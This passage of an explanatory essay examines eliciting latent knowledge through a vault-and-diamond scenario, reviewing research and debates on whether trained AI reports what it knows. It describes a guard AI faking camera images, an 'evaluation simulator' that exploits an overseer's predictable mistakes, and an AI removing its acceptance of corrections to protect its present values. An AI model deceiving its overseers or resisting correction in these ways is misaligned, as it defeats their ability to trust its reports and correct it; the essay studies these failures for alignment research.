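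This works because the operator knows what she was trying to do. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An equally clever observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks for them, and finds nothing wrong.

Christiano and colleagues reply by describing a more thorough simulator. It reasons with the same ideas as a person but checks all one hundred flaws, so it spots number 9 and matches the operator's label. It would still miss a trick that depends on an idea no person has. For example, a superhuman AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that human physicists don't understand. The direct translator would report the theft, but the thorough simulator would report that the diamond was safe. No operator could include such a run in the training data, because she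 could not stage it.

The repair helps because an overseer with the thorough simulator would catch tricks that a person could have worked out but didn't. Christiano and colleagues reject it because they want a method that works in the worst case, however capable the AI becomes. Giving the operator AI assistants improves the labels, but in their view it leaves the same gap wherever the vault's AI knows something the assisted operator doesn't.

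### A penalty on complexity

Another fix is to keep the same labels but penalise complicated reporters, so that training favours the simpler of two equally accurate ones. Alexander gives an example of why this might help. If nobody in the training data had purple hair, an AI punished for killing humans could learn either "don't kill humans" or "don't kill humans without purple hair". Most people would expect the AI to learn the simpler rule.

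The direct translator looks simpler at first. The predictor has already computed the diamond's location, so the translator only needs a rule for looking it up, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason about what they see.

The comparison can reverse when the predictor is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simulator takes 10 million numbers to specify for any predictor, because its size depends on how people think. If the predictor uses concepts much like ours, the translator might take 1 million numbers, and the penalty would select it. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond and which as a room. It might then take 50 million numbers, and the penalty would select the simulator.

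Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with atoms isn't particularly realistic, but they think it plausible that translation would already be complicated for existing neural networks. If so, greater capability could make this repair less effective, because a more capable predictor may have a larger and stranger model of the world while the simulator stays the same size.

### Honesty and truthfulness

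These arguments defeat particular proposals but don't rule out a cleverer one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves a limit on what feedback can guarantee.

They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with decisions and scores added. An arrow into a decision shows what the AI can observe when it decides, and an arrow into a score shows what the score depends on. In a diagram of the vault, *Y* is whether the diamond is there. Arrows run from *Y* to the camera image, and from the image to both the AI's answer *D* and the overseer's verdict *E*. The score *U* depends on *D* and *E*. No arrow runs directly from *Y* to *U*, because the overseer cannot observe the diamond directly and so cannot base the score on it.

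Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent for someone who can't observe it directly, even if they can infer it. Astronomers used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out roughly where Neptune was before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI can also know more than the overseer while looking at the same data. A drone might send its laser-scanner readings to a person who sees only a cloud of points, while the drone's software infers the shapes of nearby objects.

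The diagrams can also represent changes in circumstances. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Then the wind gauge jams at zero. If the AI's score depends on the real weather, its best policy is to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it adopts the best-scoring policy after every such change. No real AI meets this standard, but the standard lets them separate failures of skill from other failures.

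An answer is truthful if it is correct, so that *D* = *y* when *Y* = *y*. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. In symbols, the answer *y* is honest if, for every alternative *ŷ*,

Prₐ(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Prₐ(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations),

where Prₐ is a probability in the AI's own model of the world.

Two football referees show how honesty and truthfulness can differ. The first trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside, he repeats their mistake. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but false, but he had the correct information and rejected it because his model of the situation was wrong.

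Under Theorem 4.1, honesty and truthfulness coincide when the AI's capability exceeds some threshold and its observations would let anyone with an accurate model of the world determine the answer. The proof has three steps.

1. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors, shows that an agent can score well under every change of circumstances only if its model of the world is accurate. If its expected score is never more than δ below the best possible, its probabilities are wrong by at most about *c*δ, for some constant *c*.
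2. Because the observations settle the answer, an accurate model gives the true value of *Y* a probability of 1.
3. The AI therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − *c*δ. Once *c*δ is below one half, no other value can be as probable, and the AI's best guess is the truth.

If *c* were 5, for example, an AI whose score was always less than 0.1 below the best would be above the threshold, where the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Greater capability would solve the suspicious referee's problem, but not that of the referee whose linesmen gave him a false report.

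The result assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing except its score. A reporter that only answers questions might satisfy this assumption, but a guard whose actions change the room doesn't. Within these limits, the theorem supports the idea that developers can get honest answers by rewarding true ones. If the score depends on the truth, even an AI that lacks some of the information does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be true.

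Statisticians have scoring rules that reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities, and economists have auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve the problem. Scoring rules need the true outcome, and an auction gives people a reason to be honest only while it is taking place. A reporter has to stay honest after training, about facts nobody will check and with no reward for its answers.

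### A thousand correct labels

Friedl and colleagues illustrate how an AI trained on easy cases can go wrong on hard ones by describing an AI that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the developers hope the AI will later catch faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 examples, all correctly. An honest AI that recognises the faults scores 1,000, and so does an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call the second AI an evaluation simulator, a broader name for the human simulator, since the overseer need not be a person. Both AIs then check 100 new programs, each with a fault the engineer would miss. The honest AI reports all 100 faults and the simulator reports none. If the engineer graded these answers too, the simulator would get 100 points and the honest AI would get zero.

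This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. In Alexander's example, developers reward a robot for putting strawberries in a metal bucket, but it learns to throw red things at bright objects. Outside the training environment, it might use the same skills to tear off someone's red nose and throw it at a streetlight.

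Lemma 1 in the paper gives the general argument. Suppose two scoring rules, *U* (the intended measure) and *Ũ*, have the same best policies throughout training, but in some new situation every policy that is best under *Ũ* does very badly under *U*. An agent that always follows the best policy under *Ũ* will get the best training score under *U*. A procedure that may output any agent with the best training score may therefore output this one, which will do very badly under *U* in the new situation.

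Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. One scoring rule rewards true answers and the other rewards agreement with the overseer. If the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, the two rules favour the same answers in training and different answers where the overseer would be wrong. Training that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may then produce the evaluation simulator.

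### Ten predictable mistakes

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The effect depends on whether the AI can predict which ones.

| Labels used in training | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 990 correct, 10 random slips | 990 | 990 |
| 990 correct, 10 predictable mistakes | 990 | 1,000 |

If the engineer occasionally presses the wrong button, the correct answer is still the best prediction of the label for each program. Both AIs give the same answers and lose the same ten points. But suppose the engineer always approves programs with a particular timing fault, which appears only when two parts of the program run at once. The simulator learns to approve them too and gets full marks, while the honest AI reports the fault and loses ten points.

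Developers often train this kind of classifier with a logarithmic penalty, which is so large for confident mistakes that it magnifies a difference of ten points in 1,000. If an AI gives each of its answers a probability of 99%, its penalty is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, for each answer that matches the label, and −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for each one that doesn't. Over the whole set, the simulator's penalty is about 10 and the honest AI's is about 56.

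Theorem 5.1 generalises this case. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI can observe, the overseer's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the overseer makes any learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This follows almost directly, because the score rewards agreement with the overseer, so the best-scoring agent gives whichever answer is most likely to match the overseer's. Greater capability makes this more likely, since an AI must predict the overseer well before it can exploit the overseer's mistakes.

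The guarantee is narrower than it may sound, however. An AI could learn to be honest about everything except the timing fault and still score 1,000. It would give the same answers as the simulator in training, but it would still report the 100 subtle faults in the new programs. The theorem excludes this AI only if "robustly capable" means getting the best score in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Ten predictable mistakes guarantee dishonesty only about the cases that the engineer gets wrong in training. Whether the dishonesty spreads further depends on how the AI generalises. One exception is easier to learn than a long list, but if the engineer made ten different kinds of predictable mistake, a model of the engineer might well be simpler than ten separate exceptions.

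### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that even faultless feedback can't guarantee an honest AI, because a simulator would get the same perfect score. Training may produce either one, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of each.

The paper calls a training strategy "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If the honest AI and the simulator have equal scores and the developers cannot tell which one they will get, then almost by definition they may get the simulator. The more informative part of the theorem is the condition for a tie, which is that the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Any human overseer of a much more capable AI would probably make mistakes somewhere.

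The paper's abstract describes the result as a limit on feedback-based training that depends only on the AI's behaviour. In ordinary training, the score does depend only on behaviour, but the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers starts from a particular network and reaches some solutions more easily than others, even when their scores are equal. If it reliably reached the honest solution, and developers had good evidence that it did, the strategy would not be indifferent and Theorem 5.2 would not apply. The theorem also doesn't cover training that rewards or penalises what happens inside the network.

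Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This strengthens their negative result, because feedback can't guarantee honest reporting even when a shared vocabulary should make it easier. But it limits their positive result, Theorem 4.1, which would not apply to an AI with no equivalent of "the diamond is in the room". They ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. A shared vocabulary also removes the main reason to think that translation would be complicated, so in the theorem's setting a preference for simple reporters has a good chance of breaking the tie correctly.

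### Could training break the tie?

In some small problems, correct feedback probably would teach a capable AI to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center proposed a test in which a robot moves around a grid containing rocks, walls and a diamond. The diamond sits on a plate that measures weight, and two cameras record only the colour of what is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model has to distinguish a diamond that stayed in place from other objects that produce the same readings. The article's author saw "very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn" in such problems, so success in them would be only weak evidence that correct feedback would work for a superhuman guard.

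For harder cases, Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of making training favour the direct translator, including a penalty on computation time. A translator can reuse the conclusions the predictor has already computed, whereas a simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. This advantage might grow as the predictor does more computation. The objection is that a person's reasoning about the training questions may not take much computation to imitate, while a translator might have to use a great many variables in a predictor with 10¹³ of them. Harder questions help only if the translator can still answer them, and neither reporter could read an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less decisive than their earlier ones, and they leave open the possibility that a clever set of questions would make honest reporting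 take the least computation.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but a simulator seems to need the complete video. The counterexample is a careful robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, the overseer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or the overseer's belief in it is certain saves time but misses the theft.

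Another test swaps the predictor for one that works differently. Alexander compares this to playing Klingon to someone hired to translate Chinese. If the translation is still fluent, the translator was making it up. A direct translator should produce nonsense when its predictor changes, while a human simulator should answer as before because it needs only the video. But a simulator could pass by memorising what its usual predictor looks like and producing nonsense for any other. This would not take much memory if the predictor had a short description, such as a few laws of physics applied to many atoms.

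All these counterexamples describe reporters that could exist, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would usually find them. Language models give reasons to expect either outcome. Developers first train these models to predict text written by people, so they have practice at working out what a person would say before anyone asks them to report what they know. Alexander's example is a model that answers a question about breaking a mirror with "seven years of bad luck", because that is what people often say. He guessed, without trying it, that the same model would call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. This skill at predicting people could make the simulator easy to learn. The same training also gives the model words for most things people care about, which should make translation easier too.

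Developers can't yet choose which solution an AI learns. Christiano, who leads ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize". He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

### ARC's prize and its later work

In December 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that some solution to ELK works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered outsiders $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples published so far and so required ARC to think of a new one. It offered $50,000 for a promising strategy that ARC had not considered, or one that would take a new idea to defeat.

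The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. An entry could win a prize even if ARC later found a counterexample, so a prize did not mean the problem was solved.

Several approaches tried to identify the simulator by how it works. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator has to do much of the same computation as any other model that predicts people, so developers could look for similarities between a reporter and a model known to predict human behaviour. Some simulators are harder to identify. One of ARC's counterexamples picks its answers at random from the things a person might believe, using the predictor's internal state only as the source of randomness. Its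 answers would depend on what the predictor had computed without reporting any of it.

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to the approach described earlier, which checks whether a diamond appears on the screen for the normal reason. A method that could recognise abnormal reasons would not have to choose between reporters based on their answers. ARC warned at the time that finding the explanations it needed inside a network seemed difficult and might be impossible. Its more recent overview describes this line of work as "mostly on the back burner".

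The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on predicting a network's behaviour from its internal numbers instead of running it on many examples. This could help detect a reporter that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its training answers would all be honest, but an explanation of why they were correct might reveal the condition. The work is still far from achieving this. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than running it on random inputs, but the result concerns networks with random internal numbers, which have learned nothing. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for such networks.

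Christiano says the programme rests on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

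Even if correct feedback taught an AI to report what it knows, the problem of the vault would not be fully solved. The overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem. It also calls the question of what an AI should be aligned to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

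## Would a superintelligence not understand what we meant?

A common objection to the diamond story is that a guard clever enough to outwit any thief would also understand that its makers wanted the diamond and not a picture of it. On this view, a superintelligence would fake the camera image only if it had failed to understand the most obvious part of its job.

An early version of the dispute began with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. He suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then building a powerful AI to produce whatever that system recognised as happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if the system counted them as happy people.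 Hibbard objected in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He later accepted that his proposal had a flaw, as Soares notes in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), but others turned his reply into a general argument.

### Loosemore's incoherent nanny

Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses an AI that is told to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Its programmers protest that they meant nothing of the kind, and the disaster happens only if the AI replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks people find this believable because they assume, without noticing, that such an AI can never doubt a conclusion it has reached.

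1. A superintelligent AI knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When its makers protest that a plan violates their intentions, the AI has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. An AI that carries on regardless treats its reasoning as infallible, which contradicts what it knows.
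4. A superintelligence would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.
5. Therefore even a badly designed superintelligence would make itself safe.

The first premise is true, but the second confuses a mistake by the AI with a mistake by its makers. Suppose the guard has concluded that a photograph on the lens will earn REWARD, and the vault's owner protests that she wanted the diamond. The guard learns that its makers chose a poor training signal, but it has no reason to change its conclusion, because the photograph does earn REWARD. The protest would reveal an error in the guard's reasoning only if the guard had been trying to do what the owner wanted. A guard could be willing to revise any of its beliefs in light of evidence and still fake the picture.

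The fourth premise has a related problem. An AI needs a reason to redesign itself, and its reasons come from the aims it already has. Soares describes an AI that values cheap robots imitating happy people. Its makers can still correct its values with further training, but the AI can foresee that more corrections will make it value the robots less, so fewer of them will exist. That is a loss by its present standards, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that accepts corrections.

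In an exchange about an earlier version of his argument, Loosemore also asked why anyone would expect an AI to blunder so badly over human happiness and then make no mistakes when people try to switch it off. This is a good objection to stories in which an AI misunderstands people, since an AI with a poor grasp of human psychology would probably fail at both. But it doesn't apply to the guard that fakes the picture, because that guard understands the owner perfectly well.

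Loosemore's paper is more persuasive about how people will build AI. He contrasts systems that reason from explicit statements, including a statement of their goal, with systems in which many small elements settle into a state that roughly satisfies many weak constraints at once. He knew of no human-level system of the first kind, while he counted all of the world's roughly seven billion people as examples of the second. Today's neural networks are closer to the second kind, and nobody writes a one-line goal into them, so the literal-minded nanny is a poor model of current AI. But Alexander's guard has no one-line goal either. Training adjusts its whole network according to the overseer's levers, and a reward for a faked picture can shift many weak constraints as well as it can shift a single rule.

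Loosemore also disagreed with Yudkowsky about an AI that has to check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone's brain before checking. Yudkowsky is right about an instruction like "Obtain the overseer's approval", which specifies an outcome the AI can achieve by putting a photograph on the lens. Loosemore is right about "Ask the overseer before doing anything to the camera", because it restricts what the AI may do, and an AI that really follows it cannot satisfy it by forging approval afterwards.

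### Pinker's competent engineers

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls several such scenarios "self-refuting", including one in which an AI floods a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. Part of his argument is about the people who would build the AI.

1. Only very gifted engineers could build an AI this powerful.
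2. Gifted engineers test a machine before giving it control of anything important.
3. Testing would reveal that the AI does the wrong thing.
4. Therefore nobody capable of building such an AI would put it in charge.

Pinker supports the second premise with the history of safety engineering. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics.

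Pinker leaves the third premise unstated, and it fails in the vault. When a factory accident injures a worker, the injury appears in the statistics. But if a photograph hides a theft from the vault's camera, the night is recorded as a success, because the record comes from that camera. Engineers could run a million tests, look at the last image from each, and find nothing wrong. Competent engineers would also send someone into the vault, and by the earlier calculation, occasional inspections can be enough. So Pinker's argument is sound where people can check results independently, and it gets weaker as results become harder to check.

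In an example from Soares, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm in 2002 to develop an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Genetic algorithms improve designs by repeated variation and selection. In a simplified model of a circuit board, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A test in the simplified model would have missed this trick. The researchers did find it, but it relied on a radio, which engineers already understand.

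The rest of Pinker's case is about the AI itself.

1. An AI that could rewire human brains would need enormous intelligence.
2. Working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence.
3. So the AI would know what its makers meant.
4. Therefore it would not wreak havoc by misunderstanding them.

This argument is valid, and its conclusion is probably true. But an AI can do harm without misunderstanding anyone. Pinker himself writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He is arguing against the fear that a superintelligence would want to dominate people. By the same reasoning, being intelligent wouldn't make it want to carry out its makers' intentions either.

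Pinker might answer that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, as he says in both texts. An intelligent guard would weigh REWARD against the diamond's safety if it wanted both, but one that wants only REWARD has no conflicting goals to balance. Pinker also jokes that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. In Alexander's story, however, nobody gives the guard a sentence to misread, because it learns its job from two levers.

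### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answered the earlier version of Loosemore's argument in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In it, a man summons a superintelligent genie, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this cannot have happened, because the genie was smart enough to understand him, powerful enough to help him, and had not been made malicious. Bensinger points out that the man has overlooked the possibility that the genie understands the wish completely and can grant it, but acts on something else.

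In Bensinger's argument, programmers give a young AI its goal before it understands much, and it becomes a superintelligence later. By then it could explain exactly what they should have written, but they needed that explanation when they set the goal. They might tell the young AI to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to understand them, but they would have to express that instruction in terms it can already use, and a mistake in those terms would carry over into the goal it adopts.

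A standard description of planning shows where knowledge comes in. A planner gives each action *a* the value

*V*(*a*) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P* is how likely the planner thinks each outcome is and *U* is how much it values that outcome. It then chooses the action with the highest value. Learning a new fact changes *P*. If *U* depends only on the picture, learning that the makers wanted the diamond leaves it as it was.

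Knowing the intention could still change what the guard does if it expects the owner to discover the theft and punish the guard. It would then protect the diamond for REWARD, but only as long as it thought a fake might fail. For the knowledge to change the guard's goal, *U* has to refer to the intention. The guard would have to value whatever its makers wanted, and treat what they wanted as something it has to find out.

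The earlier figures for the strong AI, 98% success at guarding and 99.9% at faking, show how much difference this makes.

| What the guard values | Value of guarding | Value of faking |
|---|---|---|
| REWARD from an overseer who trusts the camera | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| The diamond's safety | 0.98 | 0 |
| What its makers wanted, if it thinks diamond and picture equally likely | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| What its makers wanted, if it is 99% sure they meant the diamond | 0.98 | 0.01 |

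A guard that values what its makers wanted needs to understand very little about them. Guarding the diamond keeps it safe and also produces the right picture, so this guard would choose to do it if it thought there was more than about a 1.9% chance that the makers wanted the diamond. Loosemore and Pinker argue that a superintelligence would understand its makers, but the table shows that even complete certainty about their wishes would not lead a guard that values REWARD to protect the diamond.

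The training signal in the vault does not favour the right aim. Soares warns in a footnote that an intelligent system whose rewards depend on observations will behave as intended only until it gains decisive control over those rewards. He concludes that its goals must concern outcomes in the world. In the vault, that means the goal must be the diamond's safety rather than a camera image of it.

### Contraception and natural selection

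Soares uses the example of human beings to show that understanding need not change an aim. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. This closely parallels the vault. Pleasure usually led to children, just as the picture usually indicates a diamond. People knowingly use contraception to have the pleasure without the children, much as the photograph provides the picture without the diamond.

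One clear case is enough to prove that an intelligent being can understand the process that made it and still follow its own aims. The analogy is weaker as a guide to what AI will do. Natural selection has no intentions, which is why Soares puts the word in quotation marks, whereas developers can explain what they intend and correct mistakes they see coming.

Some people do reject contraception because of what they believe is the purpose of sex. They generally believe God gave it that purpose, and they already care about what God intends. This fits Bensinger's account, because learning of an intention motivates people who already want to fulfil it.

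Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, objects that evolution got what it was selecting for. Despite contraception, humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical species of great ape. Critics replied that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more children than others but reduces everybody's fertility can spread until the species dies out. By this measure, people who choose to have small families are falling short. Others answered that groups with larger families will make up more of later generations.

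This dispute is about how much reproductive success was lost when human aims diverged from reproduction, and it doesn't affect Soares's basic point that they diverged. But the vault's overseer is in a worse position, because even if evolution succeeded, it did so with a signal that tracked the real outcome, which the overseer doesn't have. Natural selection depends on whether genes are actually copied, so a picture of a child doesn't count as a child.

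In a late 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identified a more important weakness. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. By contrast, a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in its training, from an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers can then try to make it value those concepts.

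### Concepts first, goals later

Bensinger assumed that an AI gets its goal first and understands people later. Language models usually first learn to predict text, which requires some grasp of what people mean, and developers then train them to act as assistants. This strengthens the old objection. If the model already has a concept of what the developers meant, training might only need to direct the model towards it.

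People had noticed part of this before chatbots became common. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises one researcher's doubts that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, but AI systems have learned to do both from examples.

Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), applied similar reasoning to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. He grants that MIRI's researchers always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he argues that they also expected difficulty with a separate task they called value identification, which means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Understanding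 values isn't enough for this, because an AI that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. When asked moral questions, GPT-4 gave sensible answers about as reliably as an ordinary person, so Barnett concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested.

One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI. Barnett expected near-future AI systems not to fail at such a task. A year later he restated his main point more simply, saying that language models generally do what their users mean and don't follow instructions literally to a disastrous extreme.

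Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people's judgments. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get something equally complex into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

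Other participants came closer to the real disagreement. If GPT-4 can judge outcomes, then the goal "do what GPT-4 would call good" is short, no matter how complicated human values are. A critic pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the situation, whereas a language model inside the AI could have access to all the AI's information.

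Another critic argued that a better model of the world makes every concept easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak AI would need 1,000 extra numbers to represent "the diamond is safe" as its goal and 800 to represent "the overseer believes the diamond is safe". For a strong AI that already has both concepts, the figures might fall to 10 and 8. The intended goal would then take a hundredth as many numbers to specify, but the other goal would still take fewer, so a preference for simplicity would still select it. Greater understanding helps only if it makes the intended goal easier to specify compared with the alternatives.

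Barnett's argument is convincing about value identification, and language models now routinely make I-know-it-when-I-see-it judgments of this sort. But the vault's overseer never had trouble identifying values. Anyone can say that a stolen diamond is a bad outcome, and so can GPT-4 if someone tells it that the thief has the diamond and a photograph covers the lens. If GPT-4 sees only the camera image, it will approve of the outcome, as the overseer does. Barnett quotes a definition of value identification that requires a function whose input is a complete physical description of the universe. In the vault, nobody except perhaps the guard has an accurate description of even one room.

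### Directing an AI at what it already understands

Developers could use the guard's knowledge more directly by making one of its own concepts its goal. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (Seth Herd, 2023) responds to an argument that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made in a public debate. Mitchell called it a fallacy to suppose that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still think eliminating humanity was a reasonable way to fix climate change. Herd agrees with Bensinger that knowing what people want doesn't make an AI want it. But he thinks Mitchell's objection is half right, because developers can use what the AI knows when they set its goals.

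Earlier researchers had largely dismissed this idea because they feared that an AI might become superhuman suddenly, before anyone could stop it. Developers would then have to set its goals before it learned anything. Herd argues that neural networks improve fairly predictably, at least below human level, so developers can pause training when a model understands human concepts but is not yet dangerous. He discusses three ways to use the pause, and the vault tests each one differently.

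Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly this way. A limited number of human judgments can produce a wide range of good behaviour because the model already has the relevant concepts, and the judgments only need to pick them out. But in the vault, the judgments come from people looking at a screen, so they may pick out "the diamond looks safe" instead of "the diamond is safe".

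Developers can also build an agent around a language model and give it goals in plain language. "Keep the diamond safe, and tell us if the camera is wrong" is a good instruction for a model that tends to follow instructions as people mean them. Barnett's evidence helps most here, because such an agent starts out with something close to the right aim. The danger comes later, if the developers try to improve its performance by rewarding it for what the camera shows.

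A third plan, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, sets the AI's goal without using reward. Developers would get a partly trained AI to think about a concept such as "human flourishing", record which of its internal units became active, and connect those units to its critic, the component that rates how good a prospect is. The AI would then value whatever it recognised as human flourishing. In the vault, the concept could be "the diamond is in the room", and a faked camera image could not lead developers to reward the wrong goal. They would still have to check that they had found the right concept. An AI thinking about a safe diamond may also be thinking about a picture of one, and it might be hard to separate the units active for each. This problem is close to that of finding a direct translator, although developers could make some progress by having the AI think about cases in which the diamond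 is gone and the picture remains.

Herd says that these plans would produce only a loose initial alignment, which might not survive further learning. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answers that kind of worry with the apparently simple advice not to reward AIs for bad actions. Defenders of Bensinger's position say that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but doesn't correct its preferences. Their critics reply that developers can correct preferences too, by choosing what to reward. Pope's advice and this reply are both reasonable when the overseer can recognise a bad action. An overseer who trusts the camera will reward some thefts while trying to follow Pope's advice, and will punish an honest guard that keeps the diamond safe but lets the screen go blank.

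A good starting aim does give some protection against such rewards. Suppose that a guard fakes the picture in a fraction *x* of its runs, and that a single adjustable number θ sets this fraction through the function σ used earlier, so that *x* = σ(θ). The guard's average reward is 0.931 × (1 − *x*) + 0.949 × *x*. The simplest form of trial-and-error training changes θ in proportion to the slope of this average, which is

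0.018 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

The slope is 0.0045 for a guard that fakes half the time and about 0.00018, or 25 times smaller, for one that fakes 1% of the time. It is zero for a guard that never fakes the picture, because training cannot reward something the guard never tries. An AI that begins with a strong aversion to deceiving its owner might therefore keep it through much bad training. But the slope favours faking whenever *x* is between 0 and 1, and it grows until the guard fakes half the time. The calculation also leaves out the thief, who can tape up a photograph himself, so that the guard is rewarded for letting him in.

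### Motives that rule out actions

Carlsmith gives another reason to think an imperfect starting aim could be good enough. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will end up with strange drives and that pursuing them would be catastrophic for humanity. Carlsmith accepts that current training probably can't produce an AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which depends more on whether it refuses certain actions than on whether it wants exactly the right future.

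The motives he has in mind apply to actions. A person with a rule against lying asks whether a statement would be a lie, and if so doesn't make it, even if one lie now would prevent five later. Similarly, a guard might check whether each plan deceives the owner and reject any that does, however much REWARD it would bring. Loosemore had this kind of restriction in mind when he said that an AI should check first. It would stop the guard itself from faking the picture, which is the case where greater intelligence otherwise helps least.

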